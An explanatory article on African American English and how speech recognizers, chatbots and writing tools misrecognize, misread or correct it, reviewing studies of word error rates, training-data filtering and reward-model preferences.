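# Harms to Black users from voice assistants, chatbots and writing tools that misrepresent African American English

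## African American English and the tools that handle it

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar and sounds differ in regular ways from Mainstream American English, the variety that US schools teach and formal settings expect. Voice assistants, chatbots and writing programs often handle AAE worse than the mainstream variety. They misrecognize its words, misinterpret its meaning, correct it, or imitate it in ways its speakers find false. This sometimes creates extra work for Black users and sometimes insults them.

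Researchers also call African American English African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language (AAL) or Black English, and much of the public knows it as Ebonics, a blend of "ebony" and "phonics". The name Ebonics became notorious in December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, recognised Ebonics as the primary language of its African American students. The linguist John Rickford recounted in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (1997) that people writing on America Online called it "lazy English" and "fractured slang". A month after the board's decision, the Linguistic Society of America unanimously passed a resolution describing it as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

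The two sides were partly talking about different things. According to *The Vocabulary and Pronunciation of Spoken Soul* (Rickford and Rickford, 2000), nine in ten contributors to the America Online discussion thought Ebonics was just slang. Slang is vocabulary, most of it short-lived. Linguists were looking at grammar and pronunciation, whose rules speakers learn as children and follow without noticing.

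### Five features

The table lists five common features of AAE. Most of the examples come from *Finding A Voice* (2025), for which Finch, Paek and colleagues built chatbots that reply in AAE.

| Feature | In AAE | In Mainstream American English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | She be working late. | She is usually working late. |
| Absence of "is" or "are" | She working late. | She is working late. |
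| Multiple negation | I don't know nothing about that. | I don't know anything about that. |
| Completed-action "done" | I done finished my homework. | I have already finished my homework. |
| Reduced final consonants | tes', han' | test, hand |

"She working late" means the same as "she is working late" and describes what she is doing now. "She be working late" describes a habit, and it can be true even on an evening when she went home at five. Mainstream American English has no verb form for this, so its speakers add an adverb or say "she works late", which, as Rickford points out, loses the sense of an action in progress.

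In African American English, including or omitting *be* can change the meaning of a sentence, as the linguist J. L. Dillard showed with an example from his book *Black English*, quoted in The New York Review of Books in 1972. Saying of a workman that *he working when the boss come in* accuses him of working only while the boss is there, while *he be working when the boss come in* means that he was working before and after as well.

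Outsiders easily miss such distinctions. Rickford once presented the sentence "She BIN married", with the stress on "BIN", to 25 Black and 25 white people and asked whether the woman was still married. The sentence means that she is, and has been for a long time. Twenty-three of the Black listeners and eight of the white listeners answered correctly.

The other features also follow rules. A second negative strengthens the first instead of cancelling it. A speaker can also turn "Nobody ain't going" into the more emphatic "Ain't nobody going", but only because the subject, "nobody", is negative; "Ain't John going" works as a question but not as an emphatic statement. The consonant rule depends on voicing, which is whether the vocal cords vibrate during a sound. Speakers may drop the last consonant of a word if it matches the one before it in voicing. Both final sounds in "test" are voiceless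 and both in "hand" are voiced, so "tes'" and "han'" are possible. In "pant", the "n" is voiced and the "t" is not, so "pan'" is wrong. Negatives such as "can't" and "won't" are consistent exceptions to this rule.

The next sound also affects how often speakers drop a final consonant, a pattern that is hard to explain as laziness. Rickford and Rickford cite recordings of New York City adults who dropped the final "t" of words like "just" 79 percent of the time before a consonant and 32 percent before a vowel.

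### Who speaks it

Writers often say that about 80 percent of Black Americans speak AAE. Finch and colleagues give that number, and Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) give 80 to 90 percent in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. Both take their figures from earlier works. The estimate is at least as old as Dillard's book, which calls Black English the language of "about eighty percent of Americans of African ancestry". The critic in The New York Review of Books repeated the line without explaining how Dillard had arrived at it. The critic also complained that Dillard was prone to "assertions going far beyond the evidence", but did not single out this one. The estimate looks more like an expert's judgement that later writers have repeated than the result of a survey.

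There is also no better number to replace it. *Datapoint African American English/Size of speaker community*, an entry in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, states that "there is no documentation of the size" of the community. Its contributor recalls, without certainty, a figure of 80,000 and marks the entry as uncertain. Black Americans made up about 13.6 percent of the US population in 2022, so 80 percent of them would be more than thirty million people, and the gap between the two published figures suggests that nobody has counted the speakers.

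Counting speakers of African American English requires deciding which features make someone a speaker. In Walt Wolfram's 1969 results from Detroit, reported in Rickford (1997), *Unequal partnership*, lower-working-class Black speakers used multiple negation 78 percent of the time and left out "is" or "are" 57 percent of the time, compared with 8 and 5 percent for upper-middle-class Black speakers. Both groups often reduced their final consonants, at rates of 84 and 51 percent respectively. A definition based on consonant reduction would probably include many more Black professionals than one based on leaving out "is" or "are".

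African American English also varies by place. Habitual "be" appears to be more common in cities than in the countryside, and "skreet" for "street" is mainly Southern. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion-detection software, was limited to Los Angeles because the label AAVE covers so many regional dialects. The evidence on age only partly fits the usual picture of a youth dialect. Wolfram found that children and teenagers generally used the distinctive pronunciations more than adults did. In a later Detroit study that included only adults, published in 1992, Walter Edwards found that the oldest speakers were the most likely to say "ah" for the vowel in "find".

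The same person also speaks differently in different settings, with more AAE features in a conversation on the street than in a sermon. Most people call it code-switching when a speaker changes varieties to suit the listener or the occasion. Many linguists prefer "style shifting" and reserve "code-switching" for moves between separate languages, according to ORAAL, a University of Oregon website on African American Language. All speakers shift styles, but speakers of AAE do it under more pressure than most because the wrong choice can harm them.

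### Discrimination against speakers

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) lists education, housing, employment and the criminal justice system as places where AAE speakers in particular face bias. A phone call can be enough to trigger it. Rickford and Rickford count more than a dozen studies that asked listeners to identify speakers as Black or white from recordings, some shorter than two and a half seconds. Listeners were typically right 80 to 90 percent of the time, in many cases even though all the speakers read the same standard sentences. A landlord or employer can therefore make a fair guess at a caller's race before meeting them, and act on it.

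People at work may judge a speaker on a single word. In 1995 the television programme *60 Minutes* asked Arch Whitehead, a Black recruiter of corporate executives, what would happen if a Black applicant for a Wall Street job said "aks" for "ask". He laughed and said the man would not get to "aks" very often. This is only one recruiter's opinion, but placing executives was his job. Whitehead also said that at home he wanted to be done with "all that nice English" and go back to saying "dis and dat".

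Schools have disadvantaged AAE speakers for longer than software has. Standardized tests have mostly been written for white, middle-class speakers of mainstream English, so a question that is clear to them may be ambiguous to a child who speaks AAE. ORAAL counts this as one of several causes of lower scores, and connects the mismatch between home and school language to the disproportionate number of AAE speakers in special education and speech therapy. At a trial over Black English in Ann Arbor, Michigan, linguists testified together that it was a valid alternative to standard English, as William Labov recounts in *Objectivity and commitment in linguistic science*.

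Correction has not even been a reliable way to teach mainstream English. Rickford reports that students at Aurora University, near Chicago, who drilled the contrasts between AAE and mainstream English cut the AAE features in their formal writing by 59 percent in eleven weeks. In a conventionally taught group, those features rose by 8.5 percent.

Sandoval and colleagues write that, given this history, Black Americans have had good reason to hesitate before using AAE outside personal settings. This caution extends to phones and laptops, and many Black Americans say they code-switch for machines much as they do for employers.

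### Three kinds of tool, four kinds of failure

A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa first uses speech recognition software to turn sound into text. Other software then works out what the user is asking for and answers, usually in a synthetic voice. If the speech recognition software gets a word wrong, the later steps use the wrong word.

A chatbot usually works from typed text. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of writing to predict what comes next. What the model learns about AAE depends on how much AAE that writing contained and whether the examples were genuine.

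Writing tools correct, complete or revise the user's own words. They include phone autocorrect, email software that finishes sentences, and ChatGPT when someone asks it to polish a letter. The categories overlap, since ChatGPT is also a chatbot and people can talk to it aloud.

Voice assistants, chatbots and writing tools can all misrepresent African American English (AAE). In AAE, "she be working late" means that she regularly works late. A voice assistant gets the sentence wrong if it writes down "she'd be working late". A chatbot that has the right words still misinterprets them if it treats them as being about tonight and advises the user to hold dinner. A writing tool that changes "be" to "is" produces a grammatical sentence in standard English but changes the meaning. A chatbot that tries to sound Black may produce "she be working late right now", which is an error in AAE because habitual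 "be" doesn't describe a single occasion. People also imitate AAE, and Sandoval and colleagues cite research on non-Black Americans who mimic or mock it on social media.

The same failure can do more than one kind of harm. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types, and two of them often arise with dialect. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for one group than for another, and Shelby and colleagues connect it with alienation, added labour and the loss of a service or its benefits. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from companies including Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The word error rate, which is roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

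Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. A grammar checker that underlines every habitual "be" as a mistake does this by treating a correct form of someone's language as a defect in their writing. The user may feel insulted even if they lose no time. Distinguishing this harm from unequal performance is useful because a company could close the gap in error rates and still sell an assistant that mocks its customers. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that a vague label like "algorithmic bias" can hide the extent of the harm and who suffers most from it.

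### Black users and AAE speakers

The Koenecke figures compare speakers by race. Researchers often use race as a proxy for dialect because it is easier to record. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* openly uses demographic information as a sign that a person is more likely to speak AAVE, and notes that some Black people do not speak it and some speakers are not Black. Finch and colleagues recruited AAE speakers to judge their chatbots. Sandoval and colleagues recruited Black Americans who were familiar with AAE, which is a looser criterion because a person can know a variety well and seldom use it.

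Treating Black participants as AAE speakers can distort a study's results in either direction. If half of them rarely use AAE and so have few problems, the results will understate the trouble that heavy users have. Recruitment can skew a sample toward people who rarely use AAE. Of the 104 people in Sandoval and colleagues' survey, 81 had attended at least some college, and the Detroit study found the grammatical features of AAE much rarer among professionals. But a gap between Black and white users may come from accent rather than grammar, since many Black Americans keep their accent when they speak the mainstream variety, or from something unrelated to dialect, such as a spelling checker that rejects a person's name.

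Accent does not always match race either. Listeners who can identify most Black speakers as Black by voice are far less accurate with highly educated Black speakers. They were right about half the time in one early study and between 8 and 18 percent of the time in another. Findings about "Black users" therefore average over people whose speech a recognizer may handle very differently. Limiting the findings to "AAE speakers" leaves out Black users who have trouble with these tools for other reasons.

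## How voice assistants mishear African American English

Voice assistants can make errors with AAE at two steps in turning speech into text. AAE's pronunciation affects the step that matches sounds to words, and its grammar affects the step that estimates which words are likely to go together. There is strong evidence that pronunciation matters, but researchers have disputed since 2020 how much grammar adds.

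### From sound to action

A speech recognizer starts by measuring the sound. OpenAI's Whisper, for example, takes 30 seconds of audio at a time and measures how strong the sound is in each of 80 bands, from low pitch to high. An acoustic model then estimates which speech sounds or words could have produced those measurements. Developers train it on recordings paired with transcripts, so it learns the pronunciations in those recordings.

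If few people in the training recordings drop the final "t" of "test", the model has few examples from which to learn that "tes'" means "test". In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that commercial automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems produced "tess" for "test" and "neck" for "next". Vowels caused similar mistakes, such as "cot" for "caught" and "pen" for "pin".

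Several words often fit the same sound, so a recognizer uses a language model to estimate how likely each one is, given the words around it. This helps in a noisy kitchen, but it favours common sentences over rare ones, and a sentence that is ordinary in AAE may be rare in the text the model learned from. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example "I be in my office by 7:30", which means that the speaker is usually there by then. A recognizer may turn it into "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which is a plan for one morning. One wrong word can also lead to another. If the software has replaced "melting" with "cooking", "rice" becomes a better guess than "ice".

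Older speech recognizers join a separate acoustic model to a separate language model, while Whisper does both jobs in one network, which writes the transcript piece by piece. Researchers often run wav2vec 2.0 without a separate language model, and its output stays closer to the sound. Mojarad and Tang (2026) looked informally at transcripts from both models in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. They noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often wrote "tes" for "test" and "dat" for "that", while Whisper more often gave the standard spelling or a different word.

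Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied how speech recognition errors affect software that classifies how tutors talk to their students. The recognizer was less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors, and the classifiers were then less accurate for Black tutors too. The classifiers rated Black tutors' talk as higher in quality than white tutors' talk when they used human transcripts, but not when they used automatic ones.

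### Word error rate

Nearly all the research reports word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with one made by a person:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "She be working late on Fridays" and the recognizer produces "She is working late Friday". It substituted "is" for "be" and "Friday" for "Fridays", and deleted "on". That makes three errors in six words, an error rate of 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the software inserts enough extra words. The transcript also loses the habitual meaning, so an assistant that used it to set a reminder would probably set it for one Friday instead of every Friday.

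Word error rate counts all errors equally, even those that don't affect meaning. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, give the example of a speaker who stumbles and says "on the on the rise". A transcript reading "on the rise" has two deletions in five words, an error rate of 40 percent, but it leaves out nothing a listener would want. They also scored transcripts for similarity of meaning. Of 766 transcripts with error rates above 80 percent, 247 were still at least moderately similar in meaning to what the person had said.

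The measure can also make an error look smaller than it is. If the recognizer had changed only "be" to "is" in the example, the rate would have been a fairly low 17 percent, even though the meaning of the sentence would have changed.

The human transcripts in the main collection of AAE recordings use standard spelling for most pronunciations, so a recognizer that writes "tes" for "test" gets an error even if the speaker said it that way. The transcripts do preserve grammar, so if a speaker says "she working" and the software adds "is", the addition correctly counts as an error.

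### The 2020 comparison of five companies

The best-known measurement comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which compared 73 Black speakers with 42 white speakers, using interviews transcribed by human experts. The Black speakers lived in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. Their interviews belong to the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which most later studies of AAE recognition also use. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and in Humboldt County, California.

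The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 from each group, matching the two sets by the speakers' age and gender and by clip length. They ran all 19.8 hours of audio through speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. Transcripts were close to worthless, with at least half the words wrong, for 23 percent of Black speakers' clips and 1.6 percent of white speakers' clips.

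Black men had the highest error rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. This pattern may not hold everywhere. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of users' experience of recognition errors, describes another test in which women who spoke minority dialects had the worst results.

Error rates varied with dialect as well as race. A linguist counted the AAE features in 150 of the Black speakers' clips, and the researchers divided each count by the number of words in the clip to get a "dialect density". This density averaged 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. Black speakers' median error rates fell in the same order, from 0.38 to 0.31 to 0.20. The Rochester median was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento.

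Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the software was at fault. The companies kept their language models private, so the researchers used public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, as stand-ins. They measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a sequence of N words:

perplexity = exp( −1/(N − 1) × the sum of log P(word | all earlier words), from the second word to the last )

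Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gave every word a probability of one in fifty would have a perplexity of 50. GPT-2 predicted two phrases better when they followed mainstream grammar. Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". For "where they from", it was 570, compared with 20 when "are" was included.

Across all the clips, however, GPT-2's perplexity was lower for Black speakers than for white speakers (45 against 55). The researchers put this down partly to the Black speakers using fewer different words. On this evidence, the Black speakers' clips should have been slightly easier for the language models to predict, so the models could not explain an error rate nearly twice as high.

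In the last test, the researchers compared 206 pairs of identical phrases, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the". Each pair came from a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Since the words were the same, the difference had to come from how they sounded. The researchers concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because developers had trained them on too little Black speech. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, also looked for the cause in sound. They compared measures of speech rhythm with error rates in a reading task, where speakers don't choose the grammar.

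The identical-phrase test is good evidence that sound alone can produce a large gap, but it is weaker evidence that grammar adds nothing, because it included only phrases that a white Californian had also said. That requirement excludes almost all phrases like "he a pastor".

### The objection about old tapes

The 2020 study took its recordings of white and Black speakers from different collections, which different people had made with different equipment. The Princeville interviews were on cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned this but thought it was unlikely to affect their main results.

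Li and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2, then a leading model, on interviews from CORAAL. Its error rate was 56 percent for Princeville, about double the 25 to 27 percent for two places in Georgia. They then ran it on 316 utterances from *This Side of the River*, a documentary in which Princeville residents talk about everyday subjects in similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. The error rate on the film was 29 percent.

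So recording quality may have caused many of the errors that seemed to come from Princeville's dialect. The comparison is imperfect, because people may speak more carefully for a film crew than for a linguist, and 316 utterances is a small sample. Li and colleagues call for more work on speaking style. They also found that Princeville's wording was harder to predict from the other CORAAL interviews than any other place's. Because Princeville's dialect and recording quality were both unusual, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the errors.

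The objection also applies to some later work. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested four models trained on large amounts of untranscribed speech. The best, WavLM, had an error rate of 28 percent on CORAAL and 21 percent on interviews with white speakers. But the white speakers were recorded in a sound-treated booth, and automatic ratings of audio quality were higher for their recordings, at 3.0 against 2.3 on a five-point scale for one of the two measures.

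Three findings suggest that a gap would remain even if all speakers were recorded with the same equipment. In the 2020 study, the interviews from Washington and Rochester were all recorded digitally in 2016, but Washington had the higher dialect density and the higher error rate. Its median error rate of 0.31 was also well above the medians of 0.18 and 0.15 for the two groups of white Californians. Scott and colleagues used recordings of consistently high quality from a single region and still found more errors for Black speakers. Martin and Tang compared sentences from Black speakers within CORAAL and found that those with AAE grammar were transcribed less accurately, even after adjusting for background noise and speed of speech.

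Li and colleagues write that recognition of AAE still falls short and that this will probably make it harder for African Americans to benefit from the technology. Their result is best read as a reason to doubt the exact size of the 2020 gap, especially the Princeville figures.

### What AAE grammar costs

Martin and Tang chose habitual "be" because it sounds the same as the "be" in "I will be there" or "be quiet". If a recognizer handles one worse than the other, the sound of the word itself can't be the reason. They found 376 habitual and 2,974 other uses of "be" in CORAAL and ran the surrounding speech through Google's commercial recognizer and DeepSpeech, an open model from Mozilla.

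Google's system correctly transcribed 72 percent of the ordinary uses of "be" and 33 percent of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech got 39 percent of the ordinary uses right and 8 percent of the habitual ones. Google's system also made more errors on the words just before a habitual "be", with an error rate of 55 percent, compared with 37 percent before an ordinary one.

The researchers also gave the software everything the speaker said until the interviewer next spoke, since more context should help it work out ambiguous words. The accuracy of Google's system rose to 77 percent on ordinary "be" but fell to 29 percent on habitual "be." The extra words may have made its language model favor the mainstream reading more strongly. DeepSpeech became more accurate on both.

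That study tested software from 2020 on one word. Mojarad and Tang's November 2026 paper directly compares a feature of pronunciation, reduced final consonants as in "tes'", with a feature of grammar, missing "is" or "are" as in "she happy". They tested five open models on 10,036 stretches of speech by 223 CORAAL speakers. The models were Whisper tiny.en, two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and two older-style systems with separate parts.

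Utterances missing an "is" or "are" had word error rates 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the model. A reduced consonant made the software more likely to mishear that word, but it raised the error rate of the whole utterance by at most about three points, and in most of the models that increase disappeared under stricter analysis. When both features occurred together, their effects added together, although the researchers could not rule out a moderate interaction.

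This result and the finding that sound is the main problem can both be right, though they seem to conflict. In the clips that Koenecke and colleagues coded, an average clip of 47 words had 3.5 features of AAE pronunciation and only half a feature of AAE grammar. A rare grammatical feature can cause serious errors each time it occurs and still explain little of the average error rate. Those errors would mainly affect the people who use AAE grammar most.

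Mojarad and Tang's figures may also exaggerate the contrast. They used software to detect dropped consonants, and its results matched one human coder's in 64 percent of cases and the other's in only 41 percent. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller. The researchers did not mark other AAE features, and a speaker who leaves out "is" may well use several of them in the same sentence, which would make the missing verb's effect look larger. The sentences with and without the verb also came partly from different sets of recordings, some made in the 1960s, so the objection about tapes applies here too, though the analysis did allow for differences between speakers.

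The models are older than the paper's date suggests. Whisper tiny.en, which had the lowest error rate of the five at 28.5 percent, is the smallest English-only version of a model from 2022. The paper measures how much two features raise the error rate, but it has no white comparison group, so it does not measure a racial gap. Bigger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature on the error rate did not consistently shrink. This may be the paper's most useful result for judging newer systems.

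### The gap since 2020

Scott and colleagues published their Pacific Northwest study in October 2025 but tested the companies' systems in 2022. They used four speakers from each of four groups: African American, white, Mexican American ("ChicanX" in the study) and Yakama, a Native American people. All were from Washington State, which removes the regional difference that complicated the 2020 comparison. Speakers read single words inside a fixed phrase, "write ___ today", so grammar could not affect the results.

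The average error rate was 20 percent for Black speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. It was 23 percent for Mexican American speakers and 21 percent for Yakama speakers. The table shows the results for Black and white speakers next to those from the identical-phrase test, the nearest equivalent in the earlier study.

| Company | Identical phrases, Koenecke and colleagues: Black / white speakers | Word lists, Scott and colleagues: Black / white speakers |
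|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% / 12% | 24% / 14% |
| Google | 17% / 11% | 26% / 16% |
| Amazon | 18% / 8% | 9% / 7% |
| IBM | 21% / 10% | 21% / 21% |
| Microsoft | 13% / 7% | not tested |

The table shows that by 2022 the gap varied a great deal between companies, from ten points at Apple and Google to two at Amazon and none at IBM. Each group had four people, so one unusual speaker could shift any of these numbers. The table doesn't show whether any company improved, because the speakers and tasks differed.

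Scott and colleagues attribute the errors, on thin evidence, to particular vowels, especially those of speakers who pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike or keep "cot" and "caught" distinct. Of the 1,854 errors they counted in Apple's transcripts of Black speakers, four coincided with the first pattern and six with the second. Black and white speakers barely differed in their use of reduced consonants, which white speakers produced slightly more.

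The gap between accents has not consistently shrunk in newer speech recognizers, though many people hope it will close by itself as models grow. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025, comparing standard accents with the worst-served accent in each of eight sets of recordings. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, it had widened again by the end of the period, and the gap for the newest model, Meta's Omnilingual, was back at the average for the whole period.

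Progress was also less steady for minority accents. Meta's MMS model, released in 2023, had an error rate 65 points higher than the earlier Whisper model on one set of sentences read by English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda. Metzger and colleagues blame the standard tests. Developers check each new model on mainstream American English and would notice if it did worse there, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the companies' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

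The eight sets cover second-language English speakers and accents of the British Isles, but not AAE, so the study supports a conclusion about AAE only by analogy. AAE may be somewhat better covered than Nkore English, because CORAAL exists and some developers use it. OpenAI, for example, tested Whisper on CORAAL but published only an overall figure, without results by place.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine recognizers on Fair-Speech, a set of prompted recordings made on mobile phones. Black speakers had the highest error rates with every recognizer. Only Whisper large-v3 showed no clear difference between Black and white speakers. Its error rates were 10.3 percent for Black speakers and 9.4 percent for white speakers, a gap that could be due to chance. The same model did worse on Indian accents than a smaller Whisper model did, because it sometimes invented text.

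Some of the newest recognizers in that study use a large language model to write the transcript. When the study tested whether this worsens disparities between ethnic groups, the newer models were no less fair than the earlier generation, and one of them, Granite-8B, had the smallest disparity among the competitive models. The findings on AAE grammar might have suggested a worse result, since a large language model strongly favors some next words over others. Prompted speech may be a lenient test, though, because people responding to a prompt have fewer chances to use habitual "be" or leave out "is" than people chatting to an interviewer.

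Speech recognition systems can achieve low error rates on conversational AAE. Chang and colleagues note that Google's Universal Speech Model, trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio, had an error rate of 11.2 percent on CORAAL. That is far below the 35 percent reported in 2020, but without a matching figure for white speakers, we can't tell whether the gap between Black and white speakers narrowed.

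Newer voice products may respond to speech directly, without transcribing it first. Testers may then have no transcript to score, so they check whether the answer is right. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two models this way. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8 percent of questions correctly when the speaker had a General American accent and 88.1 percent when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered 94.6 and 89.8 percent correctly. The paper also tested Indian and Spanish accents, but not AAE.

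Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, reported more reassuring results for nine models that accept speech. Changing the speaker's gender made relatively little difference, while changing the language or the order of the multiple-choice answers made a large one. However, the gender result is weak evidence about dialect, and multiple-choice questions offer little chance to test how models handle AAE grammar.

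Researchers have not measured how often everyday requests from AAE speakers succeed on the current versions of Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT's voice mode, so the size of the gap in products people use today is uncertain. Tests of the recognizers available to researchers suggest that the gap is smaller than in 2020, at least for short prompted speech, but persists in most models.

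## How chatbots read and answer African American English

Typing to a chatbot avoids mishearing, but the chatbot can still misread AAE or answer it badly. The language model behind it has usually learned from very little AAE, some of which came from people who don't speak it. Developers then tune the model with scores from a second model, which may favour mainstream English. The clearest evidence that users get worse answers comes from a 2025 test of Amazon's shopping chatbot. The evidence for general-purpose chatbots is older or less direct.

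### AAE in the training text

Most of a language model's training text comes from the web. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of such text for AAE, using a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that earlier researchers had built from tweets. It labelled between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in the general collections as AAE, and 0.0009 percent in a collection limited to educational pages.

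Those shares are far smaller than the share of Americans who are Black, which is about 14 percent. The comparison is rough, because many people who write English online are not American and many AAE speakers write in the mainstream variety. But the classifier also labelled a lot of text as AAE that wasn't. Three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics, read 1,054 of the documents it had picked from C4, a widely used collection. They found AAE features in fewer than half. Among the documents the classifier rated most likely to be AAE, they found them in only 23 percent. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

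Even text with real AAE features can misrepresent how people talk. In the filtered version of C4, the readers judged that 51 percent of the texts with these features probably weren't written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and some came from company accounts on social media ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12 percent of the documents labelled as AAE shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are often in AAE, but they differ from what people write to a chatbot, and the training text doesn't mark them as lyrics.

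Developers also filter their text before training to remove offensive or badly written pages. Of 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove web pages in AAE than pages in mainstream English. C4's own filter, a list of banned words, made every AAE grammatical feature the researchers measured rarer, especially the omission of "is" or "are".

C4's word list also removes many texts that the readers considered stereotyped or inappropriate, so dropping the filters would let those texts in. Most of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation than tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so what developers collect may matter more than what they filter out. OpenAI and other companies keep the training text of their main models private, so outsiders can't check whether it has the same gaps.

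### Tuning by reward models

After this first stage, developers usually tune a model towards answers that people like. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model on those choices to score any answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives AAE low scores, this tuning can push the chatbot away from AAE without anyone intending it.

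In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into AAE using ten rules that changed grammar and ten that changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. A reward model was right if it gave the better answer the higher score.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, one model gave the higher score to a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

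The researchers also compared the scores for the same text in the two varieties. With the machine-converted text, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, most by a wide margin. With 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models scored the mainstream version higher, while nine scored the AAE version higher and two showed no clear difference.

So some of the apparent bias against AAE may be a bias against clumsy conversions. In earlier ratings, AAE speakers gave text from the spelling rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs also have a weakness, because they were tweets and other stand-alone texts that the researchers had to score as answers to an empty prompt, which isn't how reward models normally work. Mire and colleagues describe a moderate preference for mainstream text, but their results for human-written text don't show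 a consistent preference in either direction.

They also report that reward models steer conversations towards mainstream English even when the prompt is in AAE. That would help explain why chatbots rarely use AAE, although many users may not want replies in it.

### Which continuation a model prefers

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the sentence "But I ain't doing no dishes" and two sensible continuations: "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five models chose the second, although the first matches the writer's English.

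The six models are Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Phi-3-Medium, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All are open models from 2024 or 2025, which anyone can download. The test material started with 17,479 tweets in AAE. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each tweet into mainstream English and then back into AAE, which helps to reveal translations that changed the meaning. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 examples, and all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived 91 percent of the time.

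The researchers split each pair of texts into an opening and a continuation and measured each model's preference in several ways. The simplest was perplexity, which is higher the more poorly a model predicts a text. Every model predicted the mainstream continuation better after a mainstream opening, as it should, but also after an AAE opening.

Perplexity alone is weak evidence of a bias against the dialect. Spellings like "Imma" are hard to predict whatever the grammar around them, and the mainstream versions may be easier to predict because another language model wrote them. The multiple-choice test, in which a model sees both continuations and picks one, measures preference more directly. Even after an AAE opening, most of the models picked the mainstream continuation more often, and Phi-4 did so 60 percent of the time. The DeepSeek model picked each continuation about half the time after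 either kind of opening. Gemma-3 picked the AAE continuation after an AAE opening 63 percent of the time.

The Gemma-3 result is shaky. In a later part of the study, the model matched AAE openings only 43 percent of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the result must depend on which examples the researchers used or on some detail of the test.

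To find out which features of AAE set off the preference, the researchers calculated a bias score:

advantage = log P(mainstream continuation) − log P(AAE continuation)

bias score = advantage after a mainstream opening + advantage after an AAE opening

The score is an average over many pairs. A model that matched both varieties equally well would score zero, because it would favor mainstream English after one opening as much as it favored AAE after the other. A high score means the model favors mainstream English overall.

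The scores were positive for all six models and all four groups of AAE features. In every model, sentences with clause-level constructions scored highest, especially those with multiple negation such as "ain't nobody". Sentences with words placed before the verb, like the "done" in "she done finished", came next. Habitual "be", which caused many errors in speech recognition, belonged to a group with a weaker effect. The scores compare different sentences, so a tweet with "ain't nobody" may also have contained other wording to which the models assigned a low probability.

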